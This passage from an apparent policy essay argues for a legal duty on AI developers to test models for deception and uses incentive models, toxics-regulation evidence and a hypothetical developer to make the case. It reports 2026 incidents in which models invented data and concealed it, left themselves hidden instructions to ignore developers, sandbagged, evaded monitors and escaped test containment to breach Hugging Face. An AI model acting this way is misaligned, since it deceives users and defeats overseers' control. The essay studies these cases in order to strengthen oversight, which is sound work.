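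California, New York and Illinois require developers to write and follow a framework, which is also management-based regulation. This requirement goes further than disclosure, since a developer with no protocols for managing catastrophic risk would break the law. But it is a minimal form of management-based regulation, because the developer decides both what to test and how thoroughly. A company could comply without running any adversarial tests for deception by arguing that its model was not yet capable enough to evade control. Illinois's audit makes it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks but does not make the frameworks more demanding.

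The requirements for transparency reports, summaries of internal use and incident reports are disclosure duties. Coglianese and Lazer classify such duties by their purpose, and California's legislature said in SB 53 that its purpose was to create "more transparency". It added that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Publication may well make developers more careful, but they fulfil these duties by reporting accurately, whatever the report reveals about the model.

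The state laws use numerical thresholds, such as 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue and 50 casualties, to define which companies and dangers they cover. None of these thresholds limits how often a model may deceive.

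## Choosing whether to mandate testing, acting on the findings, or both

A legislature can require developers to test for deception, to act on what the tests find, or both. The two duties can conflict, because a developer that must fix all the problems it finds has a financial reason not to look for them.

Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice in *Management-Based Regulation* by modelling a firm's incentives in two stages, planning and implementation. In the planning stage, the firm studies the risk and works out what steps it could take to address it. In the implementation stage, it either takes those steps or doesn't. Tests for deception belong in the planning stage, since a developer learns from them what needs fixing. Implementation means acting on the findings, for example by retraining the AI model, restricting its use or delaying its release.

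### The two-stage model

The firm's decision depends on four amounts:

- C is the cost of planning, which the firm knows at the start.
- M is what the firm gains or loses by carrying out the plan, leaving aside C. The firm learns M only after planning, so it has to start from an estimate, the expected value E(M).
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

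An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A 25 per cent chance of a $4 million fine, for example, is an expected penalty of $1 million.

By the second stage, the firm has already spent C, so it carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2. A plan that loses $3 million is still worth carrying out if ignoring it would cost $5 million. At the first stage, the firm plans if E(M) − C is greater than −P1.

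Regulation also changes E(M). An unregulated firm can drop any plan that would lose money, so its E(M) includes only possible gains. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10 per cent chance of discovering a process that saves it $1 million. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering something that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000. The firm would then not plan even if planning were free.

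### Four scenarios

Coglianese and Lazer derive four scenarios by asking what a firm would do if there were no penalties.

| Scenario | Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing | Firms that join the EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| B | No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | Planning | The Massachusetts toxics law |
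| C | Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Implementation | Firms that look for savings and find a costly way to cut pollution |
| D | No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Both | HACCP |

In Scenario B, the firm doesn't look for improvements because it is unlikely to find any, but it would use any that it found. The regulator can either penalise firms that don't plan or subsidise those that do. The regulator may only need to check that a firm made a real effort, for instance by hiring trained people to study the hazards, because the firm already has an incentive to act on what it finds.

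In Scenario C, the regulator has to combine a duty to act with some planning requirements, even though the firm would plan anyway. A duty to act alone lowers E(M), so firms may stop planning or hide any expensive options they discover. The planning requirements must at least make the firm's analysis visible.

Scenario D, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common, is also the hardest to regulate. If officials can't judge the planning, firms will write plans that keep their own costs down. If officials can judge only the planning, firms may write good plans but not carry out the costly parts.

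Deception could fall into any of the four, depending on who notices it. If a coding assistant claims to have run a program when it hasn't, customers will complain, and the developer gains from fixing it. If an AI model hides a dangerous ability during a safety test, customers may never know, and the fix could delay a profitable release. A duty to test might be enough for the first kind but probably not for the second.

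### When a developer would rather not look

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough search for deception costs a developer $2 million. It has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a fix worth $60 million to the developer, because customers will pay for a more reliable product. The expected gain is $3 million, or $1 million after the cost of the search, so the developer searches even if no law requires it.

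A law that requires developers to remedy serious deception can discourage them from looking for it. If a voluntary search is worth $1 million to a developer but has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a problem whose required remedy costs $50 million, the law adds an expected cost of $5 million. The search is then worth minus $4 million, and the developer is better off not looking. The public loses the improvements the developer would have found voluntarily, as well as the remedies the law was meant to secure.

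The developer will search only if the expected penalty for not searching is more than $4 million. If the regulator has a 25 per cent chance of catching a failure to search, the fine has to be more than $16 million.

None of the three US state laws allows a fine that large for a single violation. The highest is $3 million, so even a developer certain to be caught would save money by not searching. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but a developer that never promised a thorough search in its framework may not have violated any of the laws.

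The EU's maximum fine for a smaller developer, €15 million, is close to the amount needed. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum of €600 million would be enough even with a 1 per cent chance of detection, if the company expected to pay the full fine.

So far the example assumes that the developer obeys the duty to act. In the two-stage model, it does so only if ignoring the finding would cost it more than the $50 million remedy. The table shows what happens at different penalties.

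| Expected penalty for ignoring the costly finding | What the developer does if it finds the problem | What the search is worth | Fine needed to make it search (25% chance of detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Ignores it | +$0.9 million | None |
| $10 million | Ignores it | $0 | Almost none |
| $30 million | Ignores it | −$2 million | Above $8 million |
| $60 million | Pays for the remedy | −$4 million | Above $16 million |

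The first row is closest to the state laws, whose fines are too low to discourage developers from searching or to make them pay for an expensive remedy. A $30 million penalty is arguably worse, because it discourages the search without getting the problem fixed. Only the highest penalty makes the remedy worthwhile, but it achieves nothing if the developer never searches. A stronger duty to act on findings therefore requires a stronger duty to search.

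A developer could also search badly on purpose, for example by spending $200,000 to test situations in which it expects to find nothing. If the regulator accepted this as a search, the developer would lose $200,000 instead of $4 million. The fine therefore has to apply to inadequate searches too, and that works only if inspectors can recognise them.

### Making findings cheaper to report and harder to hide

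Legislators can also reduce what developers have to pay when testing finds a problem. EPA (2017) describes a policy that gives companies incentives to audit their own plants and to disclose and correct any violations. Four or five years into the policy, the agency credited it with prompting a number of facilities to come forward. This is encouraging, but it is the agency's own assessment, and counting the facilities that came forward provides no information about the companies that didn't.

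Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million in the example comes from fines and lawsuits over the finding, and the rest from delay. If the law protected developers that promptly reported and fixed the problem, the search would be worth minus $2 million instead of minus $4 million, and a fine of just over $8 million would be enough. Protection would make the duty to search easier to enforce but not replace it, because the cost of delay would remain. It could also leave people the AI model had already harmed without compensation, unless it covered only fines.

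Subsidies have a similar limit. Even if the government paid the full $2 million for the search, the developer would still expect to lose $2 million by searching. Subsidies are better suited to Scenario B, where the cost of the search is the only obstacle.

A developer that has found the $50 million problem may also try to conceal it. With a 25 per cent chance of exposure, concealing the problem is cheaper on average than fixing it unless the fine is above $200 million. If the chance of exposure rose to 80 per cent, a fine above $62.5 million would be enough. Coglianese and Lazer suggest punishing firms that falsify data, protecting whistleblowers and having someone independent measure some of the data. Protecting whistleblowers looks especially useful here, since the employees who run the tests see the results.

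These measures make a duty to search more necessary, because a developer that can't hide bad news has more reason to avoid discovering it.

### The Massachusetts toxics law

In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash recount that industry negotiated a compromise with the campaigners to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989.

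The law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use them, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms do not have to carry out their plans. The plans are also confidential, so neighbours can't use them to pressure firms. State officials expected firms to act because planning would reveal changes that made "economic sense for them", as in Scenario B.

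In a survey for an evaluation led by the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. The agencies that administered the law organised the evaluation, but independent contractors carried out three of its main studies (TURI, *Evaluating Progress*, 1997).

The 80 per cent figure shows that many firms will act on a plan voluntarily. It does not measure how much they did, since a facility could be counted after completing one small project, or how many projects they would have done without the law. Firms may also have skipped the projects that would have helped the public most but lost them money. Massachusetts reported that firms' documented savings exceeded the costs of the law, as one would expect if they mainly chose projects that paid for themselves.

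The state also reported that toxic chemical use fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent. Emissions fell more than the national average, but many other New England states also beat that average without comparable laws, so at least part of the improvement probably had other causes.

### Bennear's study of 14 states

A comparison of plants with and without a planning duty is better evidence. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants with and without this duty, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Those with the duty cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

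Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that facilities subject to these rules reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities, a result Bennear presented at a Harvard conference before her article appeared. For comparison, the average plant in Bui's 2011 study of toxic releases, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, released about 252,000 pounds a year. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the effect does not look trivial.

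Bennear's result is the best available evidence that a planning duty can work on its own. The Salmonella and juice results could have come from the pass marks that accompanied the plans, whereas the Massachusetts law set no target that an individual plant had to meet. However, states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways, and plants report their own releases, so some of the change could be in what they reported rather than what they released.

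How long the effect lasts is less clear. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2010) describes the reductions at Massachusetts facilities as amply documented two decades after the law passed, but continued reductions do not prove that planning was still causing them. The two-stage model gives a reason to expect the effect to fade, since a plant that has already found its cheap savings has less to gain from another search. AI developers might keep finding new problems for longer, because each new AI model can have flaws the last one lacked.

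Bui studied a wider mix of state pollution prevention programmes, including technical assistance, grants, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. She followed more than 7,100 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that average releases fell by about 12 per cent when a state adopted a programme. The fall was 24 per cent in states that adopted early and 5 per cent in those that adopted late, perhaps because plants in the later states had already learned from the earlier ones. Technical assistance and education worked best. Penalties for not reporting were mostly ineffective, except for substances regulators could easily monitor.

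This last finding is discouraging for deception testing, since officials can fine a developer for not searching only if they can check whether it searched. Planning also worked for toxic chemicals under favourable conditions, in which plants knew how to measure their releases and often saved money by using less of a chemical. A developer that finds hidden deception may not know how to measure it or save money by reducing it.

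### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

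The new model was better at persisting when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. OpenAI set that bar itself, and no published pass mark required it to hold the model back.

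The decision was probably expensive for OpenAI, because Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further, so the company lost time and sales but not its whole investment.

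This may still fit the prediction that a firm will not act on a costly finding unless a penalty forces it to, because M may have been positive. An AI agent that misreports its work wastes customers' time, and releasing it could have cost OpenAI more than the delay. If so, this was Scenario A, and it is weak evidence of what a developer would do about deception that its customers could not see.

OpenAI also had reasons to fear intervention. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Both made it riskier to release a model with a known honesty problem, though neither was a penalty for ignoring a test result. Similarly, Massachusetts firms may have carried out voluntary projects partly because they had narrowly avoided chemical bans. If threats like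 these explain the behaviour, a planning duty may work less well once public attention moves on.

OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can act on a test result even when doing so is expensive and no pass mark requires it. How often developers do this is unknown, because one that released its model despite a similar result, or never ran the test, would have had no reason to announce it.

### Incentives outside the model

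OpenAI's managers may also have thought it wrong to release the AI model, a motive the two-stage model doesn't account for. Coglianese and Nash report that Robert Kagan studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and found managers ranging from "true believers", who did more than the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. Committed managers achieved better environmental results, other things being equal. A planning duty can require the actions that committed managers take, but it can't easily create the commitment. Some participants at the Harvard conference suspected that commitment mattered more.

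Required planning may also help in a way that the calculation leaves out. Managers don't weigh every possible improvement, and many settle for results that seem good enough. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a duty to analyse a risk could help by drawing managers' attention to it. A developer might then fix a problem it had overlooked rather than chosen to ignore.

The two-stage model also treats a firm as a single decision-maker. Inside an AI company, testers may want to look for deception even when the executives responsible for sales would rather not know about it. Braithwaite's proposal that compliance staff report to the agency whenever management overrules them would strengthen the testers' position. In the model, this would raise the expected penalty for ignoring a finding without raising the fine.

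Competition makes the duty to search more important. Much of the remedy's $50 million cost in the example could be business lost to rivals during the delay. A duty to act would also delay rivals that found similar problems, but a rival that searched less carefully would find fewer problems and could take the customers. Every developer of comparable AI models should therefore have to carry out the same minimum search.

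All of these calculations depend on an estimate of how likely a costly finding is, which was 10 per cent in the example. At 30 per cent, the fine needed to make the developer search would rise from $16 million to $56 million. Nobody yet knows which probability is closer to the truth for deception, so legislators can't calculate the right fine in advance. A maximum based on turnover, as in the EU, at least rises with the size of the company, and larger companies usually have more to lose from a delayed release.

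## Writing a testing duty that has no pass mark

A developer that would rather not find deception can run a token search. Without a pass mark, an inspector can't simply check the developer's score and can only compare what the developer did with what the rule required, so how legislators word the rule matters a great deal.

Suppose a developer called Calder is building an AI agent that keeps accounts and writes software for businesses. The table sets out a duty that legislators could impose on Calder, and the part of HACCP or process safety management (PSM) that each clause is based on. The numbers are illustrative.

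| Clause | What Calder must do | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | Write down how the model could deceive, whom, and what harm could follow | Hazard analysis (HACCP and PSM) |
| 2. Timing | Test after each major stage of training, before internal use, before release and after any significant change | Management of change and pre-startup review (PSM) |
| 3. Methods and access | Run at least 50 distinct scenarios 60 times each, with testers who did not train the model and who can see its reasoning and internal activity | Rules on the hazard analysis team (PSM) |
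| 4. Triggers | Investigate any suspected deception that it cannot show to be a mistake or false alarm within five working days | Critical limits (HACCP) |
| 5. Response | Keep the model at its current stage until it has found the cause, acted on it and retested; justify going ahead in writing | Corrective action (HACCP) |
| 6. Records | Keep complete transcripts where the model cannot alter them | Record-keeping (HACCP) |
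| 7. Revision | Review the plan every six months and after any trigger | Yearly validation (HACCP) and five-yearly hazard analysis (PSM) |
| 8. Safety of the tests | Before each series of tests, analyse what the model could do to people and systems outside the test | Pre-startup review (PSM) |

### How specific to be

The central drafting choice is how much detail to put in the binding text. *Management-Based Regulation* contrasts two planning rules that differ greatly on this point. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to "demonstrate a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using less. EPA requires chemical plants to write "clear instructions or steps" on eight subjects, including initial startup, temporary operations, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections.

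Under the Massachusetts wording, Calder would have to make a good faith and reasonable effort to find out how its model could deceive. If it ran one scenario 200 times and stopped, an inspector who thought this too little would have to argue that the effort was unreasonable, and Calder could reply that no accepted standard requires more. Loose wording did less damage in Massachusetts, where firms often saved money by planning well, but Calder may lose money because of what it finds.

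An EPA-style rule would list the kinds of deception that Calder must test for, such as false reports of work done, deliberate underperformance and hiding actions from monitors. The inspector could see at once that Calder had covered only one of them. But Calder could ignore any kind of deception that officials had not thought to list. EPA has less trouble with this because every chemical process starts up, runs and shuts down, and will still do so in ten years.

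EPA's list also fixes only the subjects of the instructions and leaves their content to the plant, which decides, for instance, which valve to close first in an emergency. The draft duty likewise specifies timing, staff and records, which an inspector can check without being an expert on deception, and leaves most of the choice of methods open. The first clause can include a short list of subjects as a minimum, provided that it also requires Calder to add its own.

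Coglianese and Lazer report that some regulators keep the binding rule general and put more specific criteria in nonbinding guidance. FDA's recommended temperatures for apple juice are an example. Guidance for Calder might recommend measuring evaluation awareness with questions chosen separately for each model, and the regulator could change that advice without going back to the legislature. A developer that preferred another method would have to explain in writing why it expected that method to work at least as well.

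Some developers may ignore the guidance, since the regulator cannot fine them merely for departing from it. Cautious developers may treat every recommendation as compulsory. A recommended maximum rate of deception would then become a pass mark that no legislature had voted for. It is safer for the guidance to give numbers only for the amount and variety of testing.

### How the model could deceive, and whom

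Calder's hazard analysis can start from cases that other developers have published. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released reports on six incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes one in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another in which a model could not retrieve earnings figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for.

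Part of Calder's analysis might look like this:

| Who could be misled | How | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | The model invents a missing sales figure | Remove one month's ledger and ask for the annual total |
| Safety testers | It underperforms on purpose | Repeat a test with and without a memo that penalises high scores |
| The monitoring system | It disguises a step that the monitor would block | Block the easiest way of doing a task and see what the model tries |
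| The model's own next session | It leaves instructions to hide a mistake | Read the summaries it writes for itself during long tasks |

The last row matters because an agent on a long task may write summaries and later continue from them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian report, states that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

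The juice rule lets a processor drop a hazard that is not "reasonably likely to occur", and the processor can use illness data to decide. A likelihood test would not work for deception, because a developer has few recorded cases and successful deception goes unrecorded. Calder could drop almost any form of deception it had not yet seen. The draft should instead require Calder to keep a form of deception in the analysis unless it can explain why the model would be unable to carry it out.

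The analysis will still miss things. In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model's summaries included instructions it had added that were unrelated to its task, including one to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. Calder should therefore add to the analysis whatever it finds by monitoring the model in training and in use.

### When to test

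Most AI laws now in force focus on release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running mainly on a research model the company never intended to release, so a duty that began at release would not have covered that model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and EU laws in mind, applies to models the company has deployed externally but only "in some cases internally".

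Even a test before internal use would have come late, because OpenAI's agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a training run. PSM's pre-startup review is designed for a danger that arrives when chemicals enter the plant. A model can start acting on the world while the developer is still building it, so Calder needs to test saved versions during training as well as the finished model.

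PSM's management-of-change requirement is the more useful template, but it exempts like-for-like replacements. An engineer can use a pump's specification to confirm that a replacement matches it, but no specification of an AI model is complete enough to show that a retrained version will behave like the old one. The draft therefore needs to list the changes that count as significant: further training, new tools, wider network access, weaker monitoring and longer unsupervised work.

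Longer tasks belong on the list because of an episode described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models usually gave up when their test environment blocked them. A model OpenAI built to work for very long periods kept trying for an hour, found a weakness and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

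A developer could avoid the clause by splitting one large change into ten small ones, so Calder should have to judge all the changes since its last full set of tests together.

### How much testing, and with what access

The third clause sets a minimum effort requirement, based on PSM's rules on who must be on a hazard analysis team. PSM can also list established methods of analysis, but no method has a comparable record of finding deception.

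Minimum effort is the first possible substitute for a critical limit. It is easy to inspect but also fairly easy to game. Calder could write 50 scenarios that differ only in the names of the people involved. It could also treat the minimum as a target and stop at 3,000 runs even though one of the last ten looked odd. A planted-flaw exercise makes gaming harder, because testers with 50 near-identical scenarios will probably miss a flaw that appears in other kinds of scenario.

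Calder complies with the requirement whether it finds deception in none of the runs or in half of them, so the requirement does not become a pass mark for the model, and compliance proves little about the model. If the model behaves the same way each time it meets a scenario, clean results from 50 scenarios would rule out only deception rates above about 6 per cent.

Access may matter more than hours spent testing. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.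 That two people found this much in three weeks is a good reason for the duty to specify access as well as a number of runs.

### What can replace the critical limit

The critical limit is the part of HACCP that is hardest to apply to deception testing. A juice plant can show by experiment that 6 seconds at 160°F kills enough microbes, so an operator who sees a lower temperature knows something has gone wrong. Calder has no experiment linking a rate of deception in tests to harm in use. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow uses of AI, such as car brakes, but think such tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models because people use them in so many ways.

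One substitute is to treat any confirmed instance of deception as a trigger. OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents come close to this, since a case can qualify without having caused harm or being part of a pattern. The trigger is a pass mark of zero if one instance blocks release, but not if it only starts an investigation, because Calder may still release the model afterwards.

A trigger of this kind penalises thorough testing. If a model deceives once in every 1,000 runs, a developer that does 100 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it deceive, and one that does 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. The minimum effort requirement partly corrects this by requiring every developer to do at least 3,000 runs.

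Developers can also exploit the word "confirmed" by leaving awkward cases unconfirmed. OpenAI's live monitoring addresses a similar problem. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Calder's clause copies this reversal of the burden of proof but allows five working days, because reviewing a test transcript is less urgent than stopping a live intrusion.

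Calder may find far too many instances to investigate separately. At the rates OpenAI found, 100,000 summaries would contain about 2,150 instructions to hide mistakes for one model and 270 for the other. Calder could investigate similar cases together, but it would then be tempted to classify a new kind of deception as one it had already investigated. The records should show who decided that two cases were alike, and why.

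Calder could also set its own limit and justify it in writing, as food producers do. Suppose it decides to tolerate invented figures in 2 per cent of runs of the missing-ledger test because its previous model invented them in 3 per cent and caused no known harm. This is a weak justification, since customers may never have noticed the invented figures. A limit that decides whether the model goes on sale is also a pass mark, even though the developer wrote it. The easiest way to game it is to choose the limit after seeing the results, so Calder should have to record its limit, with the date, before testing and tell the regulator if it later relaxes it.

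Limits set by the firm are easier to defend when they concern the quality of the test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, offers guidelines for developers. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that these include tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Calder might decide to discard the results and redesign the test if its model mentions being tested in more than 10 per cent of runs. The 10 per cent is arbitrary, but staying within the limit would only make the results usable, not certify the model as honest. Calder could still game the limit by training the model to stop mentioning tests, so its testers should also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity.

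### A reasoned argument in place of a score

Other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, use a written argument called a safety case when no single measurement can settle whether something is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could help both AI developers and governments.

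A safety case about deception has to break "this model is safe" into claims that somebody can check. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research assess its models from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
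- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a detectable trace, the lack of visible attempts in testing and internal use would be much weaker evidence. The first claim can be checked against training records, and for the model behind the Hugging Face attack it would probably have failed that check. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files or the grading code, had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced them.

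Requiring a reasoned argument can also bring back a pass mark. Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. If the regulator fixed the highest acceptable probability, developers would again face a pass mark, and would have to meet it using estimates nobody could verify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is "acceptably safe", so somebody has to decide what is acceptable even if no number is set. If officials could reject any argument they found unconvincing, they would be applying a pass mark they could not state in advance.

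Calder could game an argument by deciding to release the model and then collecting only evidence that supports the decision. The draft should require Calder to include the evidence against its conclusion and to state what finding would make it withdraw the argument. The regulator could then penalise Calder for leaving out a bad test result. An inspector can establish that omission from the records without deciding whether the model is safe.

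These substitutes work better together than separately. A minimum effort requirement stops Calder from avoiding triggers by testing very little, a suspected instance starts an investigation, and the written argument makes Calder explain why it went ahead. None of them shows that the remaining risk is small, which a kill study does show for juice.

### Acting on a finding

Suppose Calder's model invents the missing sales figure in 12 of 60 runs. Under the fifth clause, Calder must keep the model at its current stage, find the cause and act on it. A juice plant in the same position can hold the batch and heat it again, which reliably kills the microbes. Retraining is less dependable because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI's guidelines address a version of this problem by advising developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning,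 so that the model does not learn to evade the people who monitor it.

Calder should therefore retest with scenarios that it did not use in retraining. It might remove a supplier's invoice, or ask for a delivery date that appears nowhere in the files. If the model is honest about the ledger but invents the date, retraining has improved its test result without fixing the underlying deception.

OpenAI followed a similar procedure with its long-running model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, retrained the model, added monitoring and replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low severity. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked other OpenAI models to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that finds a problem in one model should have to check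 whether its other models share the cause.

The juice rule is a good starting point for the sixth clause because it requires people to record actual values when they observe them. A temperature log is trustworthy because the product it tracks cannot change it. An AI agent, however, may write much of its own record, and some models have left misleading summaries, so Calder must keep complete transcripts where the model cannot alter them. OpenAI's guidelines suggest storage that nobody can overwrite.

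Good records also let a developer test new safeguards on old failures. OpenAI replayed the July attack with its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new one.

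Testing plans need to be revised much more often than hazard analyses at chemical plants, which may be five years apart. Calder must review its plan every six months, and whenever another developer publishes a report of an incident that Calder's plan would have missed. Frequent revision gives Calder more chances to weaken the plan, so it should keep the old version and a written reason for each requirement it removes.

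### Making sure the tests are safe

Testing a capable model can itself cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do and relied on isolation to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for help with the test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes a much wider problem at both companies, although most of the incidents had not yet caused real-world harm and some came from testing that resembled red-teaming.

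The attack followed two months of warnings. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of this happen. On 27 June staff investigating a security alert found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

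OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. They were near misses, like the abnormal startups at BP's Texas City refinery. Under PSM, a company would use such events in its next hazard analysis.

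A review before the tests resumed should have asked at least the following questions. The right-hand column also draws on later incidents.

| Question | Why it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| What connects the test to anything outside it? | The software store had internet access for downloading packages, and agents got out through it |
| What will the model do if it can't finish a task? | Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible |
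| Which safeguards are off, and what replaces them? | OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe |
| Could the model act without the monitor seeing it? | METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions |
| Does the person approving the test know what went wrong last time? | The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
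| Has anyone tried the emergency stop? | On 20 September an alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours |
| Whom must the developer warn, and how soon? | OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian agency that its agents had breached a health statistics portal |

OpenAI already had the figures to answer the second question. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A reviewer could have suggested removing the unsolved tasks or giving the agents an acceptable way to report failure.

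Chemical engineers ask similar questions about pipes and tanks, but Calder also has to assume that a capable model may look for the weakest point in its own containment. Calder must therefore attack that containment itself before relying on it. If it uses a model to do so, that model may also look for weaknesses in whatever contains it. Three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published ten voluntary incident response practices on 16 October 2026. The agencies advise using AI systems for this work only where actions outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident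 Response Practices* explains.

Strict isolation may also make a deception test less informative. A bookkeeping agent with no internet, no colleagues and no incoming email has more clues that it is being tested. Calder's best compromise is probably to simulate these things inside the sealed environment and accept some loss of realism. The missing-ledger test needs a folder of invented accounts but no outside connection.

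### How OpenAI's own proposals compare

OpenAI's September guidelines overlap with much of the draft duty but go further on documentation. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The draft requires tests after each major stage of training, but it requires a written argument only if the developer wants to proceed despite a finding. OpenAI's version is better here, and legislators could adopt it. OpenAI also calls for live monitoring that automatically pauses a run, and for a safety analysis before developers use models to attack their own test environments.

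They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, fills part of this gap. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it commits OpenAI to training frontier models without live internet access.

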